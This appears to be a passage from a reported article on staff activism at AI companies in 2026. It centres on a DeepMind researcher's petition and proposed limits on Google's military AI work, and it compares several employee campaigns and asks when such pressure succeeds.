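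In February 2026 Turner wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should stand by Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He understood that Google disliked people organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to prevent a deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

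Turner concentrated on Dean because he thought that one irreplaceable person threatening to leave would worry Pichai more than a hundred ordinary researchers doing so. He also thought that if several senior people threatened to resign together, the company could offer some of them huge bonuses to stay, leaving the others unsure who was still committed. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because the final contract contained no binding limits.

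Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for Google's military work. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred the military from using Google's AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would have reviewed contracts. Google could have overruled the panel, but would have had to disclose this to all its AI employees in a yearly report. The panel's influence therefore depended on executives not wanting to explain themselves to colleagues.

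On April 1 Turner sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to people on their teams, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed before the end of April, and Turner never received an evaluation. He accepts that there may have been a legitimate reason. A policy team in the middle of a negotiation may not be free to discuss it with a researcher, but the team could have told him it wasn't free to do so.

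Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to this account. In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis defended military work in general, saying that the world had become more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 revision he co-wrote, which removed the list of things Google would not do. His argument about a more dangerous world is a better defence because it gives a reason for the change.

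### When collective pressure works

The table compares these cases.

| Case | Demand | Numbers | Company's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | Did not renew the contract, and published AI principles | Success, but Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Letter to Pichai, Google, 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600 signatures | Defended its national security work | Google signed the deal |
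| Tracking petition, Meta, 2026 | End the recording of staff computers | More than 1,600 signatures | Half-hour pauses and requests for exemption | Small concessions, then a pause after a data exposure |
| Union drive, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Recognition and limits on military work | 98% of an undisclosed number of union members | Refused voluntary recognition but joined talks | Unions have applied for a ballot |
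| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Stop racing towards self-improving AI | One resignation, with public support from colleagues | No immediate comment | Bills and a city hearing, but no known change at Anthropic |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Limits on military AI and a review panel | One author, and 250 signatures on a related petition | Hassabis referred it to policy staff | Google signed the deal without the limits |

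The number of signatures on a petition can matter less than who signs it. Suppose a contract would earn a company $50 million, and 600 employees sign a letter against it. Managers expect 2% of them, or 12 people, to resign if the company goes ahead. Replacing each would cost $500,000, or $6 million for all 12, so the contract is still worth taking. But if one of the 12 leads the training of the next model, and losing her would cause a delay costing $100 million, the company would do better to give up the contract. Managers can rarely estimate these costs so precisely, and they may also fear that giving in once will encourage more petitions.

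What a company would lose by agreeing matters just as much. Google could let the Maven contract run out without breaking any promise to the Pentagon, and Meta could offer half-hour pauses without giving up its programme. The demands in the 2026 letter were much larger, and came when Google's rivals were signing similar deals and the government was punishing the company that had refused. Staff seem to do best when they object before a company has committed itself and ask for something it can grant without losing ground to competitors. Six cases are too few to establish this as a rule, however, and a small concession may not be worth much.

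Public victories are also easier to count than quiet influence. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. It cited a lack of resources, but according to Bloomberg, internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review. If employees' objections contributed, outsiders could not have learned that from Google's stated reason. An executive who drops a plan because she expects a revolt has even less reason to say so, and there will be no petition to count. But employees can also take credit for a decision that management would have made anyway.
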